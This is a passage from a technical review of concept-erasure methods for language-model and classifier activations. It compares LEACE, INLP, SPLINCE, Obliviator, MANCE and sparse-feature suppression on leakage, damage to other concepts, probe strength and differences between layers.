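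The two features occurred independently, so correlation can't explain the loss, which came entirely from the geometry the researchers had imposed. They also trained 1,200 networks that learned their own directions. The directions for A and B were nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 13 of 240 networks when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when a filter most strongly limited their co-occurrence. The filter also changed how often each feature occurred, so rarer co-occurrence may not be the only reason for the increase. Still, networks can apparently learn to share a direction between features that rarely occur together.

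### The minimum damage to a fixed classifier

Preserving one vector does not ensure that a classifier still works. In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum damage to a classifier that is not retrained. They study class unlearning, in which a classifier must forget some classes, such as certain people's faces, but still recognise the others. They edit the activation z just before the last layer.

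Their theorem assumes that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Let U be the subspace spanned by the differences between the mean activations of the forgotten classes. Under this assumption, a linear edit makes the forgotten classes indistinguishable exactly when it deletes U. The classifier computes a score w·z for each retained class. Damage is the mean squared change in these scores on inputs from the retained classes, added up over the scores. If those inputs have the same mean square in every direction, any linear edit that deletes U causes damage of at least

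Σᵣ ‖Pᵤwᵣ‖² = Σᵢ cos²θᵢ · eᵢ

Here Pᵤ is the orthogonal projection onto U, and wᵣ is the weight vector for retained class r. The θᵢ are the principal angles between U and the subspace spanned by the weight vectors. Each eᵢ measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on the corresponding direction.

An edit T changes the score for class r by wᵣ·(z − Tz). For any z in U, Tz is zero, so the classifier loses the whole score wᵣ·z. The edit must therefore remove at least the part of wᵣ that lies in U. Orthogonal projection removes only that part, which is the minimum. An oblique map cannot do better, because nothing else in the activation can replace the information the classifier got from U. When the entries of the activation are correlated, the formula applies after whitening, and the minimum may be different.

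Cai and colleagues measured the overlap on five benchmarks of object images, face images and speaker recordings. In all five, the directions that separate the forgotten classes lay almost entirely within the subspace the classifier uses for the retained classes. A fixed linear edit can therefore do little to avoid damaging information about the retained classes.

An edit that depends on the input can escape the theorem. SCOPE computes

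M(z) = z − g(z)Pz

where P projects onto the directions to delete, and the gate g(z) is a number between 0 and 1. The gate is based on the classifier's own scores and is close to 1 when they indicate a forgotten class. A gate that is always right leaves retained inputs unchanged, so it causes no damage. With a gate that is either fully on or off, the damage is at most √α · κ, where α is the share of retained inputs on which it wrongly turns on and κ depends on how strongly the classifier reads the deleted directions. If P deletes all of U, a probe's balanced accuracy on K forgotten classes is at most 1/K plus the average share of forgotten inputs that the gate misses.

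This works because retained inputs belong to none of the forgotten classes. In the biographies, everyone has a gender label, so there is no one the gate could leave unedited. A different kind of input-dependent edit uses each person's own label to subtract the difference between the group means. This makes the means equal without deleting a direction, which avoids the geometric problem. He and colleagues tested such an edit on the radiographs with three image models. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUROC for the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited activations. Because the tube is correlated with the collapsed lung, part of the difference between the group means reflects the collapsed lung, and subtracting it from patients with the same diagnosis moved those with and without a tube apart.

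### Protecting a known task

If researchers know which task matters, they can tell the eraser to protect it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE in this way. Their eraser SPLINCE, originally called SPLICE, finds the matrix P that changes the activations least while satisfying two constraints:

P · Cov(x, target) = 0

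P · Cov(x, task) = Cov(x, task)

The first constraint gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the covariance between the activation x and the task label. Both can hold only if the directions that covary with the target and those that covary with the task share no nonzero vector. For two binary labels, this means the two covariance vectors must not be parallel.

In the example with correlated professions, LEACE turns (a, b) into (a + 0.6b, 0). SPLINCE turns it into

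(a + 0.6b)/0.64 · (1, −0.6)

LEACE and SPLINCE both keep the same number, a + 0.6b, but store it at different scales and in different directions. Originally, the average first entry is 2 higher for surgeons than for nurses. This difference is 1.28 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE.

SPLINCE can therefore help a classifier or a later layer that does not adapt to the edit, but it gives a retrained linear classifier no new information. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without regularisation make identical predictions, provided the best fit is unique. With regularisation, the predictions can differ, because a classifier may need large weights to use a signal that the edit has shrunk, and regularisation penalises large weights. On the radiographs, He and colleagues found that the AUROCs of retrained linear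 probes differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

The second constraint preserves only the covariance between the activations and the labelled task. It does not protect other concepts or nonlinear information about the task. SPLINCE also cannot remove the difference between female and male surgeons in the example, where a + 0.6b is still four times as large for the women. The conflict that He and colleagues prove implies that keeping a linear signal about profession while guarding gender overall always leaves such a difference.

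In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to protect many concepts at once. They had GPT-4 write roughly 30 short texts for each of 40,000 common words, then used a language model's activations on these texts to find a direction for each word. For a given purpose, such as making the model less toxic, GPT-4 sorts the words into undesirable and benign. PaCE then edits each activation in three steps.

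1. Approximate the activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
2. Set the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero.
3. Add back the residual, the part of the activation that the weighted sum did not explain.

Suppose an activation is u + v, with u·v = 0.5, and we want to remove v. Orthogonal projection removes the whole component along v, which leaves u − 0.5v. If PaCE's dictionary contains both directions and the decomposition is accurate, PaCE subtracts v and leaves u.

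The protection depends on that decomposition. If u is missing from the dictionary, PaCE may attribute part of it to v and delete that part. Because the dictionary has 40,000 directions and an activation has far fewer entries, many different sums can produce the same vector. The penalty selects one, which may not match how the network uses the concepts. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which can leave some of the undesirable concept in the residual. Luo and colleagues keep the residual because it may contain useful information such as grammar, so PaCE does not guarantee linear guardedness. It is better suited to steering a model's output than to hiding a concept from a new probe.

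### Limits of the eraser and its training data

An eraser may damage other information even when the data and the geometry allow a cleaner removal. Akbari and colleagues removed race, as indicated by dialect, from BERT's activations for tweets. The control concept was whether a tweet mentions another user. Their eraser preserved this information well when trained with labels for it, but the trade-off was more noticeable without them. Both runs used the same dataset and frozen model, so the additional damage came from training the eraser without those labels.

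A small fitting sample creates a different problem, because the eraser removes an estimated direction rather than the true one. He et al. show that, after whitening, the squared error in the estimated difference between the class means grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of entries in the activation and n is the sample size.

Suppose an activation has 768 entries, and the true means of two classes are 2 standard deviations apart after whitening, so the squared distance between them is 4. With 100 examples per class, sampling noise adds to the estimated difference a random vector with a squared length of about 768 · (1/100 + 1/100) = 15.4. The estimated direction is then mostly noise, and projecting it out removes only about a fifth of the squared difference between the true means. With 10,000 examples per class, the edit also deletes one direction but removes about 96% of the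 squared difference.

The radiographs provide a real example. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube but no collapsed lung. To measure the effect of sampling error, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same activations used for testing. Within the two diagnosis groups, logistic regression detected the tube with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, close to chance, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The small fitting sample therefore does not fully explain the leakage that remained after LEACE.

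The effect of unrepresentative samples is harder to interpret. Akbari and colleagues varied the mix of dialects among happy and sad tweets, using activations from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and an eraser that didn't use sentiment labels. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 20% in Standard American English, with the shares reversed for sad tweets. The trade-off was worse when the imbalance was greater. Their explanation is that a skewed sample gives the eraser a biased estimate of how race and the activations are related.

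The base-rate bound suggests another explanation. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the base rates for "happy" are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as for surgeons in the earlier example. On test tweets with this imbalance, complete removal limits sentiment accuracy to 70%, however good the eraser's estimate is. This limit doesn't apply to balanced test tweets, so a loss of accuracy on them would support Akbari and colleagues' explanation.

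### Whether a better model avoids the trade-off

Akbari and colleagues also compared four models on the biographies with their weights frozen. GPT-2's trade-off was similar to BERT's. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did clearly better than BERT, whether or not the eraser had profession labels. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat had a mild loss with the labels, and did about as well as Llama when the eraser didn't have them.

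The correlation between gender and profession is the same for all four models, so it cannot explain these differences. Akbari and colleagues attribute them to more capable models storing the two concepts more separately. That is plausible, but the models' activations also differ in size, with 768 entries in BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 in Llama and 4,096 in DeepSeek. More entries leave more room for separate directions. The researchers also used the activation of a single marker token for BERT but averaged activations over all tokens for the other models.

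Their conclusion that the trade-off reflects dependencies a model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the world, is therefore a reasonable explanation of why models differ. But even a very good model can have a trade-off. In the surgeon and nurse example, profession and gender are as separate as they can be, with an entry each, yet removing gender completely still limits profession accuracy to 70%.

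DeepSeek's small drop in accuracy is compatible with such a limit. The argument extends to 28 professions, where the error rates for women and men add up to at least the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions over professions. This limits only the accuracy after the edit, so a classifier that already makes many mistakes may be below the limit beforehand and need not lose any accuracy.

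The bound also depends on the mix of people in the dataset. If researchers sample the biographies so that every profession has equal numbers of women and men, the bound falls to zero. If an eraser fitted and tested on that sample still does damage, the damage must come from overlap in the activations or from the eraser itself, not from a correlation between gender and profession. Fitting the eraser on more data would show how much of the damage is sampling error.

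## How close current erasers come to removal without damage

Current erasers can remove a concept's linear signal with almost no measured damage. The nonlinear signal is much harder to remove. Recent methods that target it bring probe accuracy close to chance on the published benchmarks, but those probes may have missed some of the remaining signal.

### What INLP and LEACE leave behind

In their text settings, Avitan and colleagues pair each target concept with a control concept: gender with profession, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) with answer preference, and the safety of a chatbot's response with helpfulness. The table shows how accurately a newly trained nonlinear probe predicted each target, averaged over the 13 language models.

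| Target concept | Majority-class rate | After LEACE | After LEACE and two more directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

LEACE equalises the mean activations of the two classes, but a nonlinear probe can still use differences in how the activations spread around those means. To reduce these differences, Avitan and colleagues subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's and delete the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. This removes nearly all the leakage for sycophancy, but 14.8 points of leakage remain for gender and 11.5 for safety, so the signal must also lie in other directions or in more complicated patterns.

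INLP's results vary even more between concepts. In Mistral-7B, with a damage budget of 1 point, INLP left 0.3 points of leakage for sycophancy, 29.5 for gender and 34.6 for safety. LEACE left 37.0 points for sycophancy in the same model. INLP can delete many directions where LEACE deletes one, which may be why INLP also removed the nonlinear signal for sycophancy.

### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues developed, minimises HSIC between the edited activation and the target concept. For n texts, they estimate HSIC as

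(1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

where K is a matrix of similarities between the edited activations, L is a matrix of similarities between the labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between pairs of functions, one of the activation and one of the label. With a Gaussian kernel, these include nonlinear functions. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that men's activations are 0 and women's are 1 or −1. The activation itself has no covariance with gender, but its square does.

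Some earlier erasers compute nonlinear features of the activation and then remove the linear signal from those features. This stops a linear probe on the same features, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept. Obliviator is designed to produce an edited activation that stays uninformative about the concept even after a probe applies its own nonlinear functions. No closed-form solution is known, so Obliviator works in rounds. On the biographies, each round has four steps.

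1. Train an encoder, a small neural network that turns the current activation into a new vector Z.
2. Compute 1,500 nonlinear features of Z. Consider only weighted sums of these features that have zero covariance with gender.
3. Among those, find the sums that covary most strongly with the information to keep. This is an eigenvalue problem, and Obliviator keeps the solutions whose eigenvalues are at least a ten-thousandth of the largest.
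4. Use the values of these sums as the new activation, and start the next round with a new encoder.

When profession labels are available, the encoder minimises

HSIC(Z, gender) − 4 · HSIC(Z, profession) − 0.02 · HSIC(Z, X) − 0.05 · HSIC(Z, X′)

where X is the original activation and X′ is the activation at the start of the round. Without the labels, the profession term drops out, and the last two weights rise to 0.05 and 0.1.

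Akbari and colleagues keep the last two terms even when labels are available. HSIC combines many forms of dependence into one number, so the encoder can discard a weak signal about profession with little effect on the profession term. Discarding the same signal may have a larger effect when the loss compares Z with the original activation.

The zero covariance in the second step only prevents linear probes from recovering gender from the chosen features. A nonlinear probe could still recover it, so the next encoder has to further reduce the features' dependence on gender. Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single encoder without the later steps or rounds. Gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated before gender accuracy reached chance.

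### What Obliviator achieves

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with five earlier erasers, including INLP and FaRM. Obliviator brought the accuracy of predicting the target concept close to the majority-class rate on all three datasets. The table shows how many percentage points above that rate the best of the other erasers ended.

| Dataset | Target concept | Original BERT, no control labels | Fine-tuned BERT, control labels |
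|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-Mention | Race | 12 | 12 |
| Dial-Sentiment | Race | 9 | 13 |
| Biographies | Gender | 8 | 14 |

For the last column, the researchers changed two things from the column before it. They fine-tuned BERT for the control task and gave the eraser control labels, so the larger gaps don't show the effect of the labels alone. Obliviator kept control accuracy higher than the other erasers did at every level of leakage.

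Erasure still did a lot of damage in the previous section's experiment when the sample of tweets was skewed. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% by the time race accuracy reached 55%. With the 80% to 20% imbalance, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

The base-rate bound doesn't by itself explain this loss. At a race accuracy of 55%, the bound allows a sentiment accuracy of up to 75% on tweets with this imbalance, which is higher than the accuracy before the edit. Akbari and colleagues' explanation, that a skewed sample makes the eraser err, therefore remains plausible.

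One of their fairness measurements suggests that the removal may be incomplete. Using BERT's activations on the biographies, they compared the shares of women and men that a classifier assigned to each profession. Obliviator reduced the average difference from 0.0204 to 0.0147. If the edited activations were independent of gender, the difference would be zero apart from sampling error.

If the average weights all 28 professions equally, the total variation distance between women's and men's predicted professions is 28 · 0.0147 / 2 ≈ 0.21. Someone who saw only the predicted professions could then guess gender with about 60% accuracy in a group with as many women as men. This is hard to reconcile with complete removal, though the measurement may come from a round before gender accuracy had reached chance.

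The choice of probe also matters. When Akbari and colleagues tested a single large encoder, their neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine still recovered it with about 80% accuracy. After they applied Obliviator's eigenvalue step to the same vectors, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The step can't have added information about gender, so that information was already in the vectors when the neural networks scored at chance. In their main results, they therefore report the highest accuracy among three neural networks and seven support vector machines.

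### Erasing by reconstruction

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a simpler design. An encoder turns the activation X into an erased vector Z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and the gender label C. The two networks minimise

mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, C)

Because the decoder receives gender separately, Z doesn't need to carry it. A larger λ gives stronger removal.

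Reconstruction is a good measure of preservation for a precise reason. If Z is independent of C, and X determines C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the edit keeps the most information when X is as predictable as possible from Z and C. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, the edit keeps H(X|C) bits, the limit for perfect erasure described in the previous section.

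Obliviator instead tries to preserve information by maximising HSIC between Z and the activation, but a higher HSIC does not always mean that Z preserves more information. Suppose the activation has two independent entries, with variances 1 and 0.01, and Z has two entries, each scaled to variance 1. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances, which is 2 if Z contains the first entry twice but only 1.01 if Z contains each entry once. Maximising HSIC would therefore discard the second entry, even though a classifier could use it after rescaling. Obliviator uses Gaussian kernels and a different normalisation, so the effect may be weaker, but its loss can also favour the strongest signals over the most informative set of signals.

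The guarantee for the autoencoder relies on the strong assumption that gender is independent of everything else the activation encodes. In the biographies, gender correlates with profession, so no edit can remove gender completely and keep all the remaining content. The theorem also assumes that the network achieves perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, and training may not reach either.

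The measured results are nevertheless good. On BERT's activations of the biographies, the autoencoder had a better trade-off curve than Obliviator, even though only Obliviator had profession labels. Probes could still predict gender slightly better than chance.

The autoencoder's own developers ran these comparisons. Obliviator and MANCE++ also each performed best in their own developers' tests. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a competitor's, so an independent comparison could produce a different ranking. Avitan and colleagues did not use the autoencoder as a baseline.

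### How MANCE works

MANCE is designed to limit damage without a list of other concepts to protect. It is based on the idea that activations from real inputs lie on a manifold, which is a small part of the available space. For sycophancy, Avitan and colleagues estimated that activations with hundreds or thousands of entries vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions. An edit that moves an activation off the manifold may produce a vector unlike any the network normally computes, and damage many concepts at once. MANCE therefore restricts edits to directions in which nearby activations naturally vary.

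Each round edits every activation x as follows.

1. Use a neural network trained to predict gender to compute the gradient at x, the direction in which a small change to x would change the prediction fastest. Scale it to length one and call it u.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited activations. Principal component analysis of these neighbours gives the directions v₁, …, vᵣ in which they vary most, with singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ that measure how much. These directions approximate the tangent space, a flat approximation to the manifold near x.
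3. Project the gradient onto these directions and give more weight to those with more variation, which gives d = Σₗ σₗ(u·vₗ)vₗ. Scale d to length one and call it t.
4. Replace x by x − λ(x·t)t.

The multiplier λ is different for each activation:

λ = min(64, 0.1 · R / |x·t|)

R is the average distance from x to its neighbours, so no step can be longer than a tenth of that distance. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new gender probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can reveal another.

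Suppose R is 10, so a step can be at most 1 long. If the component of x along t is 5, λ is 0.2 and the step reduces the component to 4. If the component is 0.05, λ is 20 and the step takes it past zero to −0.95. The average λ in the experiments was about 29, so MANCE must often have reversed small components that its probe identified, rather than just shrinking them.

MANCE can also run after another eraser. MANCE+ runs it after LEACE, and MANCE++ runs it after LEACE and the deletion of two more directions. With damage limited to 1 point, running MANCE after INLP reduced average leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points.

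### MANCE's results on text

Avitan and colleagues tested the 39 text settings and 80 settings with celebrity photographs, 119 in total. The table gives their main results for text. The unconstrained version replaces MANCE's restricted steps with steps along the full gradient. "At chance" again means within 0.5 points of the majority-class rate, and the second number in the "at chance" columns is the eraser's coverage.

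| Eraser | Leakage, budget 1 | At chance, budget 1 | Leakage, budget 3 | At chance, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| Unconstrained version | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

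With a budget of 3 points, MANCE++ is the closest of these erasers to removal without damage. With a budget of 1 point, it did much worse on gender in three models than its average suggests. It left 21.5 points of leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 13.5 in Qwen2.5-3B, and had no edit within the budget for Mistral-7B. Relaxing the budget to 3 points brought gender leakage below 1 point in all three. Removing most of the remaining leakage therefore did some damage in these models, but the damage was small.

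#### How many settings Obliviator covered

The reported figures for Obliviator's coverage are inconsistent and need to be corrected before anyone relies on these results. The table above gives 39 settings at a budget of 1 point, but a second table, which shows the effect of adding MANCE to other erasers, gives 13. Avitan and colleagues explain there that Obliviator exceeded the budget in the harder settings.

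Their list of individual settings supports the first table. With a budget of 1 point, it reports gender leakage for Obliviator of 24.6 points in Mistral-7B, 15.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 15.4 in Llama-3.2-1B. It could not include these values if Obliviator had exceeded the budget in those settings. Obliviator also reached chance in 13 settings, which matches the second table's count, so that table may have counted only its successes. At a budget of 10 points, however, the two numbers are 19 and 17, so this explanation may be incomplete.

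Obliviator's weakness depends on how many settings it covered. If it covered all 39, which seems more likely, it did little damage but often left gender in the activations. If it covered only 13, it removed gender but did too much damage to other information.

Either result contrasts with Akbari and colleagues' finding that Obliviator brings gender prediction close to chance. For Mistral-7B, Obliviator's leakage stayed at 24.6 points even when the damage budget rose to 10 points. The run may have stopped too early, or a later step may have caused more than 10 points of damage. The two studies also used different models and amounts of training data.

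The strict definition of chance also lowers Obliviator's success count. For the safety concept in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, probe accuracy after erasure was 0.7 to 0.8 points below the majority-class rate. Avitan and colleagues count these settings as failures, although the gaps are smaller than the standard error of about 1 point.

#### Whether the probe was strong enough

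The evaluation probe is a more serious concern because it affects every row of the table. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with a neural network that had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps. The probe that guides MANCE's edits has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps, so the evaluation probe is the weaker of the two.

The evaluation probe sometimes missed information that was still present. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy was exactly the majority-class rate after LEACE, but 6.7 points above that rate after the edit that deletes two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so some must have remained after LEACE.

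Many of MANCE++'s results are also exactly at the majority-class rate. A probe that always predicts the most common class gets this score, which can happen because the concept is gone or because the probe's training failed. Training larger probes for longer, and adding support vector machines as Akbari and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two. MANCE++ clearly makes the target concepts much harder to find than LEACE does, but its score of 0.0 does not prove that they are gone.

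#### Whether staying on the manifold helps

Avitan and colleagues say the unconstrained version performs poorly because it leaves the manifold. But their comparison changes the step size as well as the direction. The unconstrained version uses the same multiplier for every activation, 29.31, which is the average of the multipliers MANCE++ used.

Using the average multiplier for every activation can make the average step much larger than MANCE's. In the example with R = 10, MANCE moves an activation by 1 whether its component is 5 or 0.05. With a fixed multiplier of 29.31, the activation with component 5 would move by about 147, almost 15 times the distance to its neighbours. Steps this large could do a lot of damage in any direction. A fairer test would follow the full gradient but keep MANCE's limit on step length. Without that test, the results show that MANCE's combination of directions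 and small steps works, but not how much the manifold contributes.

### MANCE's results on photographs

The ranking is less clear on the photographs. The table shows the results for the strongly correlated controls.

| Eraser | At chance, budget 1 | At chance, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Obliviator | 2 of 2 | 15 of 15 |
| MANCE | 23 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| MANCE+ | 17 of 22 | 27 of 36 |
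| MANCE++ | 15 of 19 | 28 of 34 |

INLP brought the most attributes to chance at a budget of 1 point, and plain MANCE did at 3 points. These counts partly reflect the choice of attributes. Few people in the photographs are bald, for example, so with only 300 test images a probe may do no better than always guessing "not bald", even before much erasure. INLP did poorly on attributes that are easier to predict, leaving 36.3 points of leakage for "male" and 39.0 for "wearing lipstick".

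But MANCE++ is less effective at removing the same attributes when it must preserve related ones. It brought "male" to chance within the 1-point budget when the controls were weakly correlated, but left 37.3 points of leakage even with a 5-point budget when they were strongly correlated. "Male" and "wearing lipstick" have a correlation of about −0.8, which limits how well any eraser could remove one and preserve the other.

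### Suppressing sparse features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate a concept from the other information in an activation. They convert the activation into a much longer vector in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, is meant to respond to a single concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) tested whether editing these features is more precise than editing the entries of the original activation. The tests used Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets, with concepts such as parts of speech and news topics.

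Sparse autoencoder features separated concepts better than the original activations, but not perfectly. Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much the distribution of an entry's values differs between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 14 categories of the DBpedia dataset, the average was 0.405 for the entries of Gemma-2-2B's activations and 0.680 for a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features. In the part-of-speech data, about 38% of the most active entries in the original activations were the same for all four categories, compared with about 18% for a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features.

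Setting a shared feature to zero would damage every concept that uses it. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore developed Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which suppresses a feature only as far as its current value points to the target concept. If the feature has the value x, APP estimates

π = p(x | target) / Σₘ p(x | concept m)

and replaces x with (1 − π)x. It leaves x unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the feature's mean for the target concept, because the estimate is unreliable there.

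Suppose a feature has a value of 4, and the target is one of four news topics. If the probability density at 4 is 0.3 for the target and totals 0.1 across the other three, π is 0.75 and APP reduces the value to 1. If the value is equally likely for all four topics, π is 0.25 and APP reduces it to 3.

Fereidouni and colleagues score an edit by subtracting the average loss of accuracy on the other concepts from the loss on the target concept. They also calculate the score using the model's confidence instead of accuracy. Two partial suppression methods, APP and AURA, scored higher on sparse features than on the original entries in 38 and 40 of 40 comparisons, respectively. Setting features to zero did so in only 19. Sparse features therefore seem to help mainly when the edit accounts for the fact that concepts still share them. APP also caused the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure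 of how poorly a model predicts text.

These scores aren't enough to place APP on the same curve as LEACE or MANCE. An edit that loses 60 points on the target and 20 elsewhere scores the same as one that loses 40 on the target and does no measured damage elsewhere. The scores also measure changes in the model's predictions, not whether a new probe can recover the concept. Where APP only reduces a feature's value, a new probe may be able to compensate. APP is thus more promising for controlling a model's output than for hiding a concept from someone who receives the activations.

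### Returning edited activations to the network

An eraser can do well on these benchmarks and still be unsuitable for studying a network. To test whether the network relies on a concept, researchers have to put the edited activation back at the same layer, so it must have the number of entries that the next layer takes as input. LEACE, INLP and MANCE keep that number, but Obliviator may not, because its output has one entry for each function it selects. In one run on the biographies, it had reduced BERT's 768 entries to three by the time gender accuracy was about 60%. A new classifier could still predict profession from those three entries with about 85% accuracy, but the rest of BERT could not use them.

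The autoencoder's erased vector may also have the wrong size, but its decoder can convert it back to the original size. Using the same gender label to decode every vector would avoid restoring gender, because the output would vary only with the erased vector. Probes for control concepts can't show whether the rest of the network would work normally with these reconstructions.

Running time also differs greatly. Avitan and colleagues timed the erasers on gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a single graphics processor and 7,200 training examples.

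| Eraser | Time to fit and apply |
|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.7 seconds |
| Obliviator | 23.6 seconds |
| INLP | 286.9 seconds |
| MANCE++ | 474.9 seconds |

Obliviator's running time depends heavily on how much of the concept it has to remove. On the full biography dataset with the original BERT activations, Akbari and colleagues needed 483 seconds to lower gender accuracy to chance without profession labels. About two thirds of that time went into the drop from 60% to chance. With fine-tuned BERT and profession labels, the whole process took 5,900 seconds.

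A few minutes or even hours of fitting would be acceptable for most uses, but MANCE is also slow to apply to new texts. LEACE edits a new activation with one matrix multiplication and an added constant, whereas MANCE has to find the activation's neighbours and estimate the local directions again in every round. This search needs a stored collection of unedited activations, which still contains the concept, so anyone who uses MANCE for privacy would have to protect that collection.

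## How the curve differs from layer to layer

A trade-off curve describes one layer of one model, and the studies with the most detailed curves used different layers. Avitan and colleagues edited language models only at half depth, while Akbari and colleagues started from final representations. This difference could partly explain why Obliviator removed gender less completely in the first study than in the second.

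The ranking of methods may also depend on depth, as it did when Canby and colleagues edited BERT.

A layer's curve covers only the activations right after the edit. Whether later layers recover the concept is a separate question.

### What can change with depth

Correlations in the data impose the same limit at every layer, because the texts and labels are the same for every layer. Any difference between the layers' curves must therefore come from how the network stores the concepts, or from the erasers and probes.

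An early layer may not have computed the concept yet. Suppose each review contains "good" (a = 1) or "bad" (a = −1), with "not" (b = −1) or without it (b = 1), and all four combinations are equally common. The review's sentiment is the product ab. An early layer might store only a and b, while a later layer also stores ab.

| Layer | Activation | Linear probe before | After LEACE | Linear probe after | Nonlinear probe after |
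|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (a, b) | 50% | (a, b) | 50% | 100% |
| Later | (a, b, ab) | 100% | (a, b, 0) | 50% | 100% |

At the early layer, positive and negative reviews already have the same mean activation, so LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear probe can still detect the sentiment there, even though a linear probe measures no leakage and no damage.

Depth also matters because most studies use the activation of a single token. Attention copies information between tokens, so one token's activation can contain more information about the text at a later layer than at an earlier one. The total information about the text in all tokens' activations cannot increase, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output.

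The number of directions that carry the concept can also change from layer to layer. LEACE removes a single direction for any two-class concept with a linear signal, so the number of directions it removes can't be used to measure this change. The nonlinear leakage that remains after LEACE and the number of rounds that INLP needs are more informative.

Finally, the removed concept's overlap with other concepts can change between layers. In the earlier two-direction model, if the overlap ρ fell from 0.5 at one layer to 0.2 at another, the control concept would lose 4% of its energy instead of 25%.

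### Activation size and edit strength

Activations can also be much larger at one layer than at another, which makes edit strengths hard to compare across layers. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Look Before You Steer* when they steered Gemma-2-2B to refuse more requests by adding directions from a sparse autoencoder to its activations. They tried the same coefficients, up to 20, at layers 20, 22 and 24 of 26.

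At layer 24, the model's output became incoherent at so many settings that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute the incoherence to the larger activation norm, or length, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. They say this increase made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong.

This explanation depends on how they applied the coefficients. Their formula adds the coefficient times the direction, without multiplying by the activation's norm. For a direction of length 1, a coefficient of 5 would move an activation by 6.7% of its length at layer 22 and 2.7% at layer 24. If they also multiplied by the norm, the added vector would be 2.5 times longer at layer 24 but the same size relative to the activation. The relative size doesn't grow in either case, so the incoherence may have another cause.

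A difference in steering strength can easily look like a difference in damage. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that in a simplified language model, weak steering raises the cross-entropy loss in proportion to the square of its strength. Steering 2.5 times as strongly would therefore raise the loss about six times as much. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss also followed a U-shape around zero strength, then levelled off under very strong steering.

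INLP and LEACE adapt to a layer's scale automatically. If all activations double, so does the edit, and an unregularised linear probe does just as well as before. But the squared distance between the original and edited activations quadruples, so the layer with larger activations appears more damaged. The edit error that Razdan and Balamurugan used avoids this by dividing the squared distance by the activations' total variance, E‖x − E[x]‖². The equivalent measure for adding a vector αv is

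s = ‖αv‖ / √(E‖x − E[x]‖²)

Using the same s at every layer is better than scaling by the norm, because the norm also includes the mean activation, which is the same for every text and carries no information. Suppose activations typically lie 45 from their mean at two layers, but their norms are 75 and 188. Scaling by the norm would make the edit 2.5 times stronger at the second layer, even though the difference in norm comes entirely from the mean.

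A few entries with very large values can dominate total variance. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, but it makes LEACE's mean squared displacement exactly 1 for any two-class concept with a linear signal, so the whitened measure can't be used to compare layers for such concepts.

### How to compare layers fairly

The comparison should change the layer and as little else as possible.

1. Use the same texts, labels, data splits, token positions and control concepts at every layer.
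2. Measure the accuracy of the target and control probes on the unedited activations of each layer.
3. Refit the eraser at every layer, with the same effort spent on tuning. A direction that carries gender at one layer may not do so at another.
4. Sweep the strength of the edit at each layer, and train new probes of several kinds after every edit.
5. Divide squared displacement by the layer's total variance, and include random edits with the same edit error.
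6. Choose edits on the validation data. If the aim is to find the best layer, choose that on the validation data too.
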